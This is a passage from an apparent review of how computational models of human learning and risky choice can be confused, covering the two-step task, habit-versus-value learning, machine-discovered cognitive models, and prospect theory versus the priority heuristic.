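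More worryingly, the planner model was the second-best fit to the latent-state agent's choices, ahead of both habit models. A researcher who compared only planning with habit, as most had, would therefore conclude that the latent-state agent plans, and collecting more data would only strengthen that conclusion.

Akam and colleagues doubt that such rules explain most of the human findings, because people usually hear how the task works beforehand and don't play long enough to pick up the regularity. They find such rules more plausible in heavily practiced players. A demanding second task normally disrupts people's apparent planning, but it no longer does after substantial extra training, as one would expect if a fixed rule had taken over.

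### Evidence from inside the brain

The confusion is most likely to arise with laboratory animals, because they practice far more than people do. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) trained 18 mice on a version of the reduced task and recorded more than 180,000 trials. The mice responded strongly to rewards and much less to their absence, so the researchers adjusted both the planner and the latent-state model to do the same. Both models then closely reproduced the animals' choices. The researchers could not determine which was right by comparing likelihoods or by using a model that mixed the two strategies.

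The researchers also measured dopamine, a chemical signal in the brain that tends to rise when prospects turn out better than expected. In the standard planner, a reward at one port raises only that port's value. In the latent-state model, it also lowers the other port's value, since only one port can be rich at a time. Consistent with the latent-state model, when a mouse won at one port and reached the other on the next trial, its dopamine response there was lower. This counts against a planner that learns the value of each port separately. The mice may still have planned ahead, because an animal could infer which port was rich and then plan how to reach it.

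Blanco-Pozo and colleagues showed that the planner's signature doesn't require looking ahead. They produced it with an artificial neural network that had two parts, one trained to predict the next observation and the other trained by reward to choose actions. The network never used its predictions to compare possible actions. The predictions only served to train the first part, whose internal activity came to track which port was rich, and the second part learned what to do in each case.

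Recordings from single neurons are ambiguous in the same way. For *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning* (2025), Miranda, Butler and colleagues recorded 661 neurons in two macaques performing the two-step task. Neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain, tracked the combination of reward, transition and choice that a planner needs. But the researchers acknowledge that these signals might instead be predictions about hidden states, which a model-free system then uses.

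### People with a muddled map

In people, there is also reason to doubt the other half of the conclusion, the 61% that looked like habit. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) argue that much of it may be planning by people who misunderstood the game. They came to this idea by accident, when a new version of the task produced results that neither kind of learning could explain and they decided that their participants must have been confused (*Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*). So they replaced the abstract instructions with a story about magic carpets or spaceships that explained the rare transitions.

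The apparent habits largely vanished. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in a conference poster of almost the same name, reported median planning weights of 0.76 for the magic-carpet story and 0.79 for the spaceship story. The equivalent figures were 0.39 for the participants of Daw and colleagues and 0.27 for 206 people in a later experiment with abstract instructions. The odds of each transition and reward were the same as in the original task. (The magic-carpet version later served as a test for Centaur, the language model trained on human choices.)

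Their simulations show how a planner with an incorrect model of the task can be mistaken for a habitual agent. One of their agents plans on every trial but learns quickly after common transitions, with a learning rate of 0.8, and slowly after rare ones, with a rate of 0.2, as if rare transitions were flukes. Suppose again that each state has one option and all values start at 0.5, and that the agent has just chosen A. A reward after a common transition gives A an advantage over B of 0.16, while a reward after a rare transition gives B an advantage of only 0.04. Averaged over the two kinds of transition, reward favors repeating A by 0.06, and the absence of reward favors switching by the same amount. The standard analysis attributes that average effect to habit, although the agent never reinforces actions directly.

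The participants' behavior gave some support to this reading. In the spaceship task, the first screen could show different images that meant the same thing. A habit attached to one image shouldn't carry over fully to another, but the effect of reward was about as strong when the image changed as when it stayed the same. The best-fitting hybrid model also failed a generative test because its simulated choices differed noticeably from the participants' in how they depended on the previous four trials.

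Still, the evidence does not rule out habit. When other researchers gave the magic-carpet story to a larger group of 59 people, they again found a mixture of planning and habit, and excluding those who had misunderstood the task made little difference. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, neither patients with damage to the front of the brain nor healthy volunteers showed signs of planning on the two-step task, though the patients planned noticeably worse than the volunteers in a more complex board game. The lack of planning among healthy volunteers probably reflects the task more than their ability to plan.

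Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, examined another way planning could resemble habit. A person might plan a whole sequence, such as "A, then the left option", and carry it out without noticing which state comes up in between. After a win, the person learns only that the sequence won, and repeats it even if the transition was rare. That looks like habit in the original task, where every win ends on the same screen. Morris and Cushman replaced wins and losses with points from −5 to 5. They reasoned that people would then think of each ending as a particular place with a changing value, so someone planning sequences would credit the place and no longer look like a habit learner. In two experiments, participants still showed the habit signature, along with separate signs that they were planning sequences. The argument depends on this assumption about how people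 think of the endings, but the result is some of the better evidence that people have model-free habits.

### Changing what the outcome is worth

The reward keeps its value in all these versions of the task, so an agent that wants coins and an agent that only follows rules for getting them can behave the same way indefinitely. Outcome devaluation, an older method from animal research, removes the reward's value but leaves the habit of seeking it in place.

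An experimenter trains a rat to press a left lever for pellets of one flavor and a right lever for pellets of another, then makes the rat ill after it eats one of the flavors away from the levers. The rat then returns to the levers, which no longer deliver pellets. If its pressing depends on a representation of what each lever produces, it should immediately favor the lever for the other flavor. If it relies on stored values for the levers themselves, it should press both as before, since nothing has happened at the levers to change those values. The final test omits pellets because a habit learner that received the now-disgusting flavor would soon learn to stop pressing for it. Using two levers rules out a general loss of appetite as the explanation for a drop in pressing on one of them.

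Devaluation tests for an internal goal. It changes the value of the outcome while the cues, the available actions and the history of reward stay the same, so a prompt change in behavior is hard to explain unless the animal represents the outcome. The reward-as-cue and latent-state agents should both fail this test, because they select an action from a cue or a hidden condition without using the coin's current value at the moment of choice.

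An agent could pass the devaluation test without step-by-step planning. It could store how often each lever has led to each flavor and multiply that frequency by the flavor's current value. It would abandon the devalued lever at once, but if the experimenter secretly swapped the levers' connections, it would choose the wrong lever until it had gathered new experience. Akam and colleagues mention the successor representation, a scheme of this type, as an approximation to planning that takes less computation. Devaluation tests whether choices adapt to a new value, and reversing the transitions in the two-step task complements it by testing whether they adapt to a new route.

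Rats respond to devaluation after moderate training but stop doing so after long training, a finding that *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* traces to experiments by Adams. Daw and colleagues suggested a mechanism that might produce a similar change, in which a planner trains a habit system to memorize the planner's recommendations and later carry them out without planning. Such habits would reflect the goal that shaped them and persist for a while after the goal was gone.

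*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) combined the two-step task with devaluation. Ninety people played two interleaved versions of the task online, one for gold coins and one for silver, with each coin worth 25 cents. Every choice cost a cent. After 200 trials, the researchers announced that the container for one kind of coin was full, so further coins of that kind were worthless. Participants then had 20 more opportunities to choose, with the results hidden. Anyone playing for the money should have stopped paying to win the worthless coins.

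People who had shown more of the planner's signature cut back more on the worthless coins, while the strength of the habit signature made no difference. So the planner's signature carries some information about whether a person is acting to get an outcome, even though several agents without such a goal can also produce it. It's much less clear what the habit signature measures, since one would expect people with strong habits to keep paying. Gillan and colleagues also note that when someone keeps paying, devaluation can't show whether the person's habits are unusually strong or their planning unusually weak.

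## Learning from reward without tracking value

The habit learner in the two-step task keeps a running estimate of what each action pays, and so do most models of human reward learning. They correct the estimate with the delta rule, which is the Rescorla–Wagner update under a more general name, with Q for the value of an action:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The difference r − Q is the reward prediction error, the gap between the reward that came and the one the learner expected. Repeated use of the rule turns Q into a weighted average of past rewards. With a learning rate α of 0.1, the latest reward makes up 10% of the average, the one before it 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on. The softmax rule then converts values into choice probabilities:

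P(a) = e^(βQ(a)) / Σ e^(βQ(i))

The sum covers every available action, and β sets how closely choices follow the values. If two actions have values of 0.7 and 0.5, a β of 5 gives the higher-valued action a probability of 73%, and a β of 25 gives it 99%.

Value-learning models became the default partly because they fit behavior in people and many other animals, in tasks ranging from simple conditioning to gambling. They also seem to match the brain, where dopamine signals resemble prediction errors. And they reduce a person's behavior to a few numbers, which researchers can compare between age groups or between patients and healthy volunteers. But Collins (2025) points out in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* that these models also succeed because they are flexible enough to fit behavior that other processes produce. For example, a good memory for the last outcome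 can look like a high learning rate.

People's estimated learning rates can differ widely between tasks, which they shouldn't if the learning rate is a stable property of a person's mind. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session. The average learning rate after a success was 0.07 in one task, 0.22 in another, and 0.77 in a task where the better option kept switching without warning. In two of the tasks, learning rates after failures changed in opposite directions with age. The fitting method doesn't explain these differences, because it recovered consistent parameters from simulated agents that used the same ones in every task. People may learn faster when the world changes faster, so the result doesn't refute value learning, but it makes it doubtful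 that α measures the same thing in every task.

### Mistakes that people don't avoid

Collins reanalyzed seven datasets with 594 participants, including children and people with schizophrenia. Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each picture in a set of two to six. Each picture appeared 10 to 15 times, mixed in with the others. In six of the datasets, the feedback was always truthful.

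With two pictures, people were soon close to perfect. With six, they improved gradually. A delta-rule learner stores separate values for every combination of picture and key, so adding pictures shouldn't slow its learning about any one of them. Researchers, including Collins, had therefore combined value learning with working memory, the small, short-lived store people use to hold a phone number in mind. On this account, people rely mostly on working memory when there are few pictures, and slower value learning compensates for its limited capacity when there are many.

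Mistakes can be used to test whether the slow part learns values. A value learner lowers its estimate for a key that turned out to be wrong, so it should become less likely to press that key again. The test needs at least three keys, because with two, each picture has only one possible mistake, and avoiding the wrong key is the same as repeating the right one. Suppose keys 1 and 3 are both wrong for the cat, and a person has tried key 1 once. If values start at 1/3 and the learning rate is 0.1, the value of key 1 drops to 0.30 while key 3 stays at 0.33. With the β of 25 that Collins used, a value learner's next mistake is 2.3 times as likely to be key 3 as key 1.

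Each time a participant made a mistake, Collins counted how often they had already made that mistake with the same picture, and how often they had made the other possible mistake. Someone who learns from failure should usually have made the current mistake less often than the other one.

Participants showed this pattern when there were few pictures, but the gap narrowed as the number grew. With six pictures, people seemed insensitive to their past mistakes in four of the five datasets that included sets of six. In two datasets, the pattern reversed for large sets late in learning, and people tended to repeat the mistake they had made more often. Random button-pressing can't explain the narrowing, because enough of it to hide the gap would have lowered accuracy far more than it fell.

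### A habit process that strengthens mistakes

None of the models that combined working memory with value learning reproduced these mistakes. Making the slow process learn only from successes improved the fit, but the model still avoided past mistakes more often than people did, because working memory guides some choices even when there are six pictures. Some other process must have made people more likely to repeat their mistakes.

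Collins therefore let the slow process treat a failure as if it were worth something, anywhere from 0 to 1. The best model used 1, the same as for a success. The update then becomes

H ← H + α(1 − H)

H is now the strength of the link between a picture and a key, rather than an estimate of reward. It grows whenever the person presses that key for that picture, whether or not the key is correct. In the cat example, pressing key 1 once raises its strength from 0.33 to 0.40, which makes the habit process 5.3 times as likely to press key 1 again as to press key 3. Working memory has the opposite tendency, and the two can cancel out when there are many pictures. In the winning version, a failure can strengthen the link less than a success does, so the habit process is somewhat sensitive to outcomes, but a failure never weakens the link.

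The complete model mixes the choice probabilities of the two processes:

P(key) = w × P(key, from working memory) + (1 − w) × P(key, from habit)

Working memory records a success in full after one trial, and the record then fades. Working memory's weight, w, is constant until the number of pictures exceeds a person's capacity, and then falls in inverse proportion to that number. For someone who can hold three pictures in mind, w is half as large with six pictures as with three. The model also allows for random presses and a general tendency to repeat the last key.

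This mixture of working memory and habit fit best in all six datasets with truthful feedback, and its simulated choices showed the human pattern of mistakes. Collins compared the models with the Akaike information criterion, which adds 2 points per parameter, because recovery simulations showed that BIC penalized complexity too heavily here. The simulations also showed that the main rival models could be distinguished. In the seventh dataset, the right key was rewarded only 92% or 77% of the time, which ought to favor a learner that averages over many outcomes. The mixture still fit best, though this dataset had only 34 participants.

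This kind of habit is quite different from the model-free learning that the two-step task was built to detect. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig had earlier proposed, in *Habits without Values*, that habits grow by strengthening recent actions without recording their outcomes. Their model reproduces habits' failure to respond to outcome devaluation. Collins's version applies the same idea separately to each picture. Some evidence from the brain supports the idea. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way brain learns*, Marcus Stephenson-Jones describes a dopamine signal that differs from the reward prediction error and may let an animal fall back on its past actions.

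### How the mixture passes for a value learner

A habit process that strengthens mistakes is useless by itself for earning rewards. Collins simulated it alone on two slot machines that paid out with probabilities p and 1 − p. It performed at chance however large the difference between the machines, because it tends to repeat whatever it chose early on, which is the better machine only half the time.

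The result changed when Collins added a crude working memory that held only the last outcome from each machine. When this memory supplied half of the mixture, the habit process developed its own preference for the better machine, and this preference grew with p much as a value learner's does.

Suppose, for example, that memory steers 14 of the first 20 choices to the better machine. If both strengths start at zero and α is 0.1, a machine's strength after n choices is 1 − 0.9^n, which gives 0.77 for the better machine and 0.47 for the worse one. With a β of 5, the habit process would then pick the better machine 82% of the time without any help from memory. Its strengths depend only on how often each machine was chosen, but they favor the better machine because the payouts influenced those choices.

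Behavior that looks like the pursuit of reward can come from working memory and habit together, though neither computes an action's long-run value. Working memory holds recent outcomes only briefly, while habit keeps a lasting record of choices. Most experiments offer only two options, and in those the combination would be easy to mistake for delta-rule learning.

The equations imply that the resemblance has limits. Strengths in this simulation never fall, so if memory keeps sending some choices to the worse machine, both strengths eventually approach 1 and the habit's preference fades. A value learner's estimates would stay near the true payout rates. Collins's simulations lasted only 20 or 50 choices, too few for this to matter much. A sudden change in the rules would make the two learners behave differently sooner. If the right key for the cat changed after long practice, each failure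 would lower a value learner's estimate of the old key but strengthen the habit of pressing it, which only working memory could break.

Collins leaves open the possibility that people also learn values. A model combining working memory, habit and value learning fitted worse than one with only working memory and habit, but it reproduced the pattern of mistakes, so the data can't exclude it. Value learning might contribute more in other tasks, and a version of it that Collins didn't test might explain the mistakes. People might also switch value learning off when feedback is truthful, but Collins thinks this is unlikely because researchers usually regard value learning as automatic.

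Collins acknowledges that choices in later tests, given when working memory can no longer help, agree with standard accounts of value learning. This is a further difficulty for the claim that people learn from reward without tracking value. *Dual process impairments in reinforcement learning and working memory systems* still combines value learning with working memory, and reports that earlier models in which the two operate independently cannot reproduce performance in the test phase. The case against value learning is therefore strongest for the mistakes people make while learning many things at once.

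### Where the delta rule loses information

Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options whose payouts, between 1 and 100 points, drifted over 150 trials. This produced about 618,000 choices, enough to train neural networks to predict people's next choices. They trained the networks by behavioral cloning, which gave no credit for earning points.

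The researchers began with 48 variants of the delta-rule model. The best one also let unused values fade and allowed for a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. They compared it with a recurrent neural network, which carries a large set of numbers from one trial to the next and can learn to use them in almost any way. They also built three hybrids between these extremes by replacing fixed equations with small neural networks and then giving those networks access to more information.

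| Model | Information used to value the chosen option | Score on new people |
|---|---|---|
| Best delta-rule model | its last value and the new reward | 60.6% |
| Neural generalization | the same, combined by any learned rule | 60.8% |
| Context model | the same, plus the values of all the options | 65.4% |
| Memory model | the new reward and a learned memory of past rewards | 68.3% |
| Recurrent network | anything in the history of choices and rewards | 68.3% |

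Eckstein and colleagues describe these scores as percentages of choices predicted correctly, but they calculated them from the log loss. Each score is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to people's actual choices. A model that gave 90% to one choice and 40% to the next would score 60%, and guessing would score 25%.

The most informative comparison is between the top two rows. The neural generalization could have learned any rule for combining an option's old value with a new reward, yet it learned something close to the delta rule and did not perform significantly better. Changing the form of the equation therefore would not solve the problem, because a single number per option, updated without reference to anything else, leaves out information that people use.

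The memory model converts the latest reward directly into a new value, without using the option's previous value. Its memory adjusts how steeply value rises with reward. Parts of this memory reflect the last few rewards and other parts reflect the whole history, so a reward of 60 points can produce quite different values at different times. The memory summarizes how rewarding the task has been, without keeping a running average for each option.

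In a recovery check, the researchers could generally identify which model had produced a set of simulated choices, because the less flexible models could not reproduce the choices of the more flexible ones. The flexible models can reproduce the choices of simpler ones much more easily, since the neural generalization, for instance, contains the delta-rule model as a special case. If people had been delta-rule learners, the flexible models could have roughly matched the delta-rule model but should not have outperformed it by nearly eight points. The gap is therefore good evidence against the delta-rule model, but much weaker evidence for the mechanism of either top model, since the memory model and the recurrent network tied despite their different structures.

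The models also behaved differently when they made their own choices in simulation. Suppose one option gives 40 and then 60 points, and another gives 80 and then 60. A delta-rule learner that starts at 50 with a learning rate of 0.5 ends up valuing the rising option at 52.5 and the falling one at 62.5, so it is more likely to stay with the falling one. People were more likely to stay with the rising one, as if they expected the rise to continue. The context and memory models reproduced this preference, while the delta-rule model and its neural generalization reversed it. Runs on one option averaged 6.9 choices for people, 7.5 for the memory model and 4.5 for the neural generalization. The memory model made somewhat fewer sweeps through all four options than people did.

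One weakness is that Eckstein and colleagues fitted a single version of each model to everyone. A network with a rich memory might infer from someone's early choices what sort of person it was predicting, which a delta-rule model with one learning rate for everyone can't do. Their further analyses indicated that this advantage did not explain the main results, though it may have contributed.

### Programs that overwrite the past

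A second analysis of the same data partly addresses that weakness. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, used a language model to write possible theories as short computer programs. The language model repeatedly edited the programs, and a search procedure favored those that best predicted choices. A further round simplified the programs while keeping their accuracy at or above a set minimum. The researchers fitted each program's parameters separately to each person, and the best programs for the four-option task still beat the standard model by an average of 5.8 percentage points, so differences between people can't account for the whole advantage.

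Automated searches of this kind can find accurate models with impossible mechanisms. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) warn that a program may fit well by using outcomes the person had not yet seen. Their system alters the data from later trials and rejects any program whose predictions for earlier trials change as a result.

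When Kasenberg and colleagues first read the programs for the four-option task, the chosen option's value seemed to follow a gradual, error-driven update. They then removed pieces of code one at a time and measured the effect on accuracy. They found that the programs didn't need the gradual update and only had to overwrite the chosen option's value with the latest reward, which reading the code had not revealed.

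The values of the options not chosen do change gradually, drifting toward an average of recent rewards from all the options. If an option pays 80 points and then 60, its value becomes 60, and the earlier 80 only raises the average toward which the other options drift. The latest reward from an option should therefore encourage people to stay with it, while older rewards from the same option should encourage them to leave. In a standard delta-rule learner, both would encourage staying. The researchers went back to the human data and found the predicted pattern, with rewards from two to ten trials earlier favoring a switch. The same mechanism would help explain why people prefer rising rewards.

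Some of the programs also predicted that, after a long run of identical choices, a single switch erases the tendency to repeat that choice. Standard models predict that the longer the run, the more likely a person is to go straight back to that option after one switch. In the human data, this likelihood rose with the length of the run up to about five choices and then declined.

The programs were produced from Eckstein and colleagues' data, and these confirmations came from the same data, so they are not independent evidence. The results also don't extend to every species. Programs for fruit flies kept a form of error-driven learning. For rats on a version of the two-step task, most programs included both planning and model-free values, but removing the model-free values usually made little or no difference to the fit. Kasenberg and colleagues treat all these programs as hypotheses that need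 testing with new kinds of experiment.

A simple test would be to give someone a low reward after a long run of high ones. Suppose one option has given 80 points many trials in a row and then gives 20. A delta-rule learner with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the option's value to 74 and probably chooses it again. The overwriting program lowers it to 20, while the other options' values have drifted up toward 80, so it probably switches. Until that trial, both would have kept choosing that option, and an observer could easily have concluded that both were tracking its long-run value.

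## Choices between gambles

In the learning experiments, people had to discover the payouts by trial and error. In studies of risky choice, researchers state the odds and payouts, for example by asking whether someone would rather have a 50% chance of $100 or a sure $40. The steps behind the answer are still hard to identify, even with nothing to learn, because two well-known theories describe completely different steps but predict the same answer for most choices.

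### Weighing everything, or comparing one thing at a time

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 and revised it in 1992. It keeps the old idea that people multiply the worth of each outcome by its probability and add up the results, but it bends both quantities. With the parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the worth of an amount x is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

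The exponent makes a second $100 worth slightly less than the first, and the factor of 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain. For gains, a probability p receives the weight

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

For losses, the formula uses 0.69 instead of 0.61. It inflates small probabilities and shrinks large ones, so for gains, 5% counts as about 13% and 95% as about 79%. A gamble with a single prize is worth w(p) × v(x). For gambles with several prizes, cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version, derives each prize's weight from the chance of winning at least that much.

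Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, proposed that people often neither multiply nor add. In a choice between two gambles that can't lose money, someone using their heuristic makes up to three comparisons:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, take the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the chances of getting the minimum. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, take the gamble with the lower chance.
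3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

The person rounds the tenth to a convenient number such as 10, 20 or 50. They stop at the first comparison that decides the choice, so a high maximum can't make up for a poor minimum. The heuristic has no parameters to fit.

Both theories explain a famous inconsistency. In one experiment, 80% of people preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second problem is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so anyone who multiplied by the stated probabilities would choose the same prize both times. In prospect theory, 80% counts as only 61%, which makes the gamble worth less than the sure 3,000. But 20% and 25% count as 26% and 29%, which are close enough that the chance of 4,000 is worth more. Someone using the heuristic takes the sure 3,000 because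 its minimum is higher. In the second problem, both minimums are zero and the chances of getting nothing differ by only 5 points, so they choose the gamble with the bigger prize.

### Forty dollars or thirty

The 50% chance of $100 has a value of 0.42 × 57.5, or 24.2, in prospect theory.

| Sure amount | Prospect theory | Priority heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 25.7 against 24.2: take the sure money | minimums differ by $40, more than $10: take the sure money |
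| $30 | 19.9 against 24.2: take the gamble | minimums differ by $30, more than $10: take the sure money |

Prospect theory predicts that people choose the gamble when the sure amount is below about $37, while the heuristic predicts this only below $10. But Brandstätter and colleagues don't intend the heuristic for choices in which one option's average payout is more than about twice the other's. The gamble pays $50 on average, so this excludes sure amounts under $25. Within the heuristic's intended range, the theories therefore disagree only when the sure amount is between $25 and $37. An experimenter who never offered less than $40 would find them equally accurate.

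Even this window depends on prospect theory's parameters. When Lopes and Oden fitted the theory to other gambles, they got an exponent of 0.55 for the value of gains and 0.70 for the weighting of their probabilities. With those numbers, the gamble is worth only about as much as a sure $24, so prospect theory also predicts that people will take the $30. The two theories then predict the same choice for this gamble throughout the range for which the heuristic is meant. Taking the $30 is therefore evidence against one set of parameters, but not necessarily against the idea that people multiply and add.

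### The case from fit

Brandstätter and colleagues tested the heuristic on 260 problems from four earlier studies that were not designed with it in mind. The heuristic predicted the majority choice in 87% of the problems, and cumulative prospect theory did so in 77%. To avoid rewarding flexibility, they took prospect theory's parameters from a different set of problems than the one it had to predict. When they instead used parameters fitted to the same problems, prospect theory predicted 87% to 99% of the majority choices, depending on the set.

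This is a respectable fit by Roberts and Pashler's standards, because a rule with no adjustable parameters could easily have failed. But in the same paper, predictions depended more on which gambles were used to fit the parameters than on which theory was fitted. Different theories fitted to the same problems made the same predictions 94% of the time on average, while versions of prospect theory fitted to different problems did so only 77% of the time.

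Predicting the majority choice is also easier than predicting each person's choices. A rule can get every majority right even if a different 40% of participants violate it each time. Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues (2013), in *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, acknowledge that prospect theory did better than the heuristic in another study that predicted individual choices. The heuristic can also be badly wrong outside its intended range. When offered a 74% chance of 88 points or an 86% chance of 19 points, most people chose the first, but the heuristic selects the second because the chances of getting nothing differ by 12 percentage points.

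### Watching where people look

Unlike prospect theory, the heuristic was meant from the start to describe mental steps, so its supporters and critics could also test whether people follow those steps. Brandstätter and colleagues timed 121 students choosing between gambles. A typical choice between two-outcome gambles took 9.3 seconds when the heuristic required one comparison and 10.1 seconds when it required three. This is only modest support for the heuristic, because closely matched options might slow people down for other reasons.

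Process tracing records what people examine before they choose. In a program called Mouselab, boxes on a screen hide the amounts and probabilities, and participants click a box to see what is inside. Someone who multiplies amounts by probabilities should often move from an amount to its probability, while someone who uses the heuristic should move more between gambles to compare their minimum amounts. Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen (2008), in *Process Models Deserve Process Data*, found that the heuristic captured some of the variation in attention to amounts but not the frequent moves between amounts and their probabilities. Of their 28 tests, 11 went the way the heuristic predicted, 3 went the opposite way, and 14 showed no significant difference.

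*Postscript* (Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2008) agreed that the moves between amounts and probabilities were the important test, but disputed what the heuristic predicts about them. People have to read the problem before they compare anything. Reading eight boxes, one gamble after the other, takes seven moves, four of which go between an amount and its probability. If the heuristic then needs a single comparison, it adds one move between gambles, so half of all the moves still connect an amount with its probability. Multiplying and adding would repeat the seven reading moves, making the share 8 out of 14, or 57%, which is much closer to the heuristic's prediction than one would have thought.

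Pachur and colleagues, who include all three of the heuristic's creators, compared these predictions with the behavior of 40 students choosing between gambles with similar average payouts:

| Move | Heuristic | Multiplying and adding | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| between an amount and its probability | 42–50% | 57% | 35–38% |
| other moves within a gamble | 20–25% | 29% | 17–19% |
| to the same item in the other gamble | 25–33% | 14% | 23–26% |

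The students' moves were closer to the heuristic's predictions, but other parts of the record fit it poorly. Students opened slightly fewer boxes when the heuristic called for more comparisons, and they looked most often at the maximum amounts, which neither theory predicted. Pachur and colleagues suspect that people return to amounts that differ a lot because these are harder to hold in memory. They also suggest that the screen layout affects the results, since earlier experimenters had drawn a line between the gambles, which may have encouraged people to search within each one. Process data narrow down the possible mechanisms, but researchers need a theory of where people look, as well as how they choose, to interpret the data.

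In a second experiment, Pachur and colleagues used only problems on which the theories made opposite predictions. When the average payouts were close, the heuristic predicted 62% of choices and prospect theory 38%. When one payout was five or six times the other, prospect theory predicted 75% and the heuristic 25%. They concluded that people switch strategies. This is plausible, but it leaves open how people know which strategy to use without first estimating the average payouts, which the heuristic is supposed to make unnecessary.

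Fiedler (2010), in *How to study cognitive decision algorithms*, pressed this objection and tested the heuristic by changing the quantities that should control each step. Fifty students chose between a safer and a riskier gamble in 32 problems. In half of these, the minimums differed by a seventh of the largest gain. Because that is more than a tenth, the heuristic predicts that students would take the safer gamble without considering the probabilities. They took the riskier one 61% of the time when its chance of the worst outcome was 5 percentage points lower, and 88% of the time when it was 40 points lower. Overall, the heuristic matched 52.6% of choices, close to the 50% expected by chance. The students largely agreed with one another about which riskier gambles were worth taking, so they weren't choosing at random. Restricting the analysis to gambles with nearly equal average payouts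 made no real difference.

I put more weight on this experiment than on the 87%, because it altered the supposed causes of the choices and the choices didn't change as predicted. But Fiedler didn't test prospect theory, so the experiment isn't evidence for it. Birnbaum (2008) notes in *New tests of cumulative prospect theory and the priority heuristic* that earlier experiments had contradicted both theories.

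A good fit to prospect theory does not show that a person weights probabilities. Pachur, Suter and Hertwig (2017), in *How the twain can meet*, simulated choices from several heuristics and fitted prospect theory to them. The fitted parameters differed between heuristics in ways that reflected how each used probabilities. They see this as a strength because researchers could use the parameters to detect heuristics. It also means that a fitted probability-weighting curve may describe the choices of someone who used a heuristic and never multiplied outcomes by probability weights.

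### Letting a network find the theory

With enough data, researchers can use machine learning to search for the theory. In a competition described in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), fairly generic machine-learning models trained on 210 pairs of gambles predicted choices better than psychological theories did. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) describes a much larger dataset, with about 13,000 problems and more than 240,000 human judgments. Even with that much data, neural networks predicted people's choices better if they were first trained on artificial choices generated by cognitive models.

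Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) used this large dataset to compare families of theories by building neural networks with different restrictions. One network could learn any value function but had to multiply the values by the stated probabilities. Another could also learn a function for weighting the probabilities, as in prospect theory. The least restricted network took both gambles as a joint input, so the value of one could depend on the other. The restricted networks learned curves much like those in the older theories, but the least restricted network predicted best once it had enough data. Peterson and colleagues used it to develop a model that is easier to interpret, which combines two value functions and two weighting functions in proportions that vary with the problem.

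In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024), Thomas, Straub and colleagues asked whether such a network had learned about people in general or only about the people in this dataset, who had taken part online. The older data came from laboratory experiments, and *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) describes their design. The expanded laboratory collection contains 694,500 decisions on 270 problems, made by 926 people who each faced 30 problems and chose 25 times in each. Participants in its later experiments earned about $11 on average.

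Networks trained on one kind of data predicted the other kind poorly. Thomas and colleagues traced much of this failure to problems in which one gamble is plainly better, such as a 50% chance of $100 against a 50% chance of $90. Online participants split more evenly between the two gambles in these problems. No sensible theory of preferences explains why anyone would want the worse gamble, so Thomas and colleagues suspected that online participants' decisions were noisier. If 95% of attentive people choose the better gamble but a third of all online choices are random clicks, the better gamble's share falls to 80%. A network trained on those choices would learn the 80% as if it were a fact about how people value money.

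To test this explanation, they added a model of decision noise to a network trained on laboratory choices. The combined model predicted the online choices better than any other model they tried, except those trained on the online data. So the network trained on the online data had a wrong mechanism in a fairly harmless sense. It had learned the conditions of the experiment along with the preferences, and it predicted less accurately when those conditions changed, but nothing suggests it had acquired a goal of its own.

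### Prediction, explanation and "as if"

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that researchers should keep claims of prediction separate from claims of explanation. A language model that forecasts choices between gambles deserves credit for prediction. If it also writes that people chose as they did because they dislike losses, it has shown that it can produce plausible reasons, but it could have predicted the choice first and found a reason afterward. To support the explanation, researchers would have to name the mechanism and test something that depends on it. They could, for example, change what counts as a loss, or use gambles that separate a dislike of losses from a dislike of risk. Wang's standard applies equally to Centaur, and to prospect theory if researchers take its equations to describe mental steps.

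Many people who use the model treat it as an "as if" model, in which people choose as if they were doing the calculation, whatever really goes on in their heads. The economist Milton Friedman's classic 1953 defense of such models uses the example of an expert billiard player, who makes shots as if working out the angles with formulas. Someone who wants to predict the shots can use the formulas even though the player doesn't. Mouselab records are irrelevant to a model used this way. An insurer setting the terms of a policy needs to know how many customers will buy it, and may reasonably prefer a model that predicts this accurately, even if its steps are imaginary, to a more realistic one that predicts badly.

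"As if" models can generalize well to new data. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) compared standard economic models with flexible machine-learning algorithms at predicting the guaranteed amount of money people consider equal in value to a gamble. The algorithms did better when the training and test data came from the same source, but the economic models generalized better to new sources.

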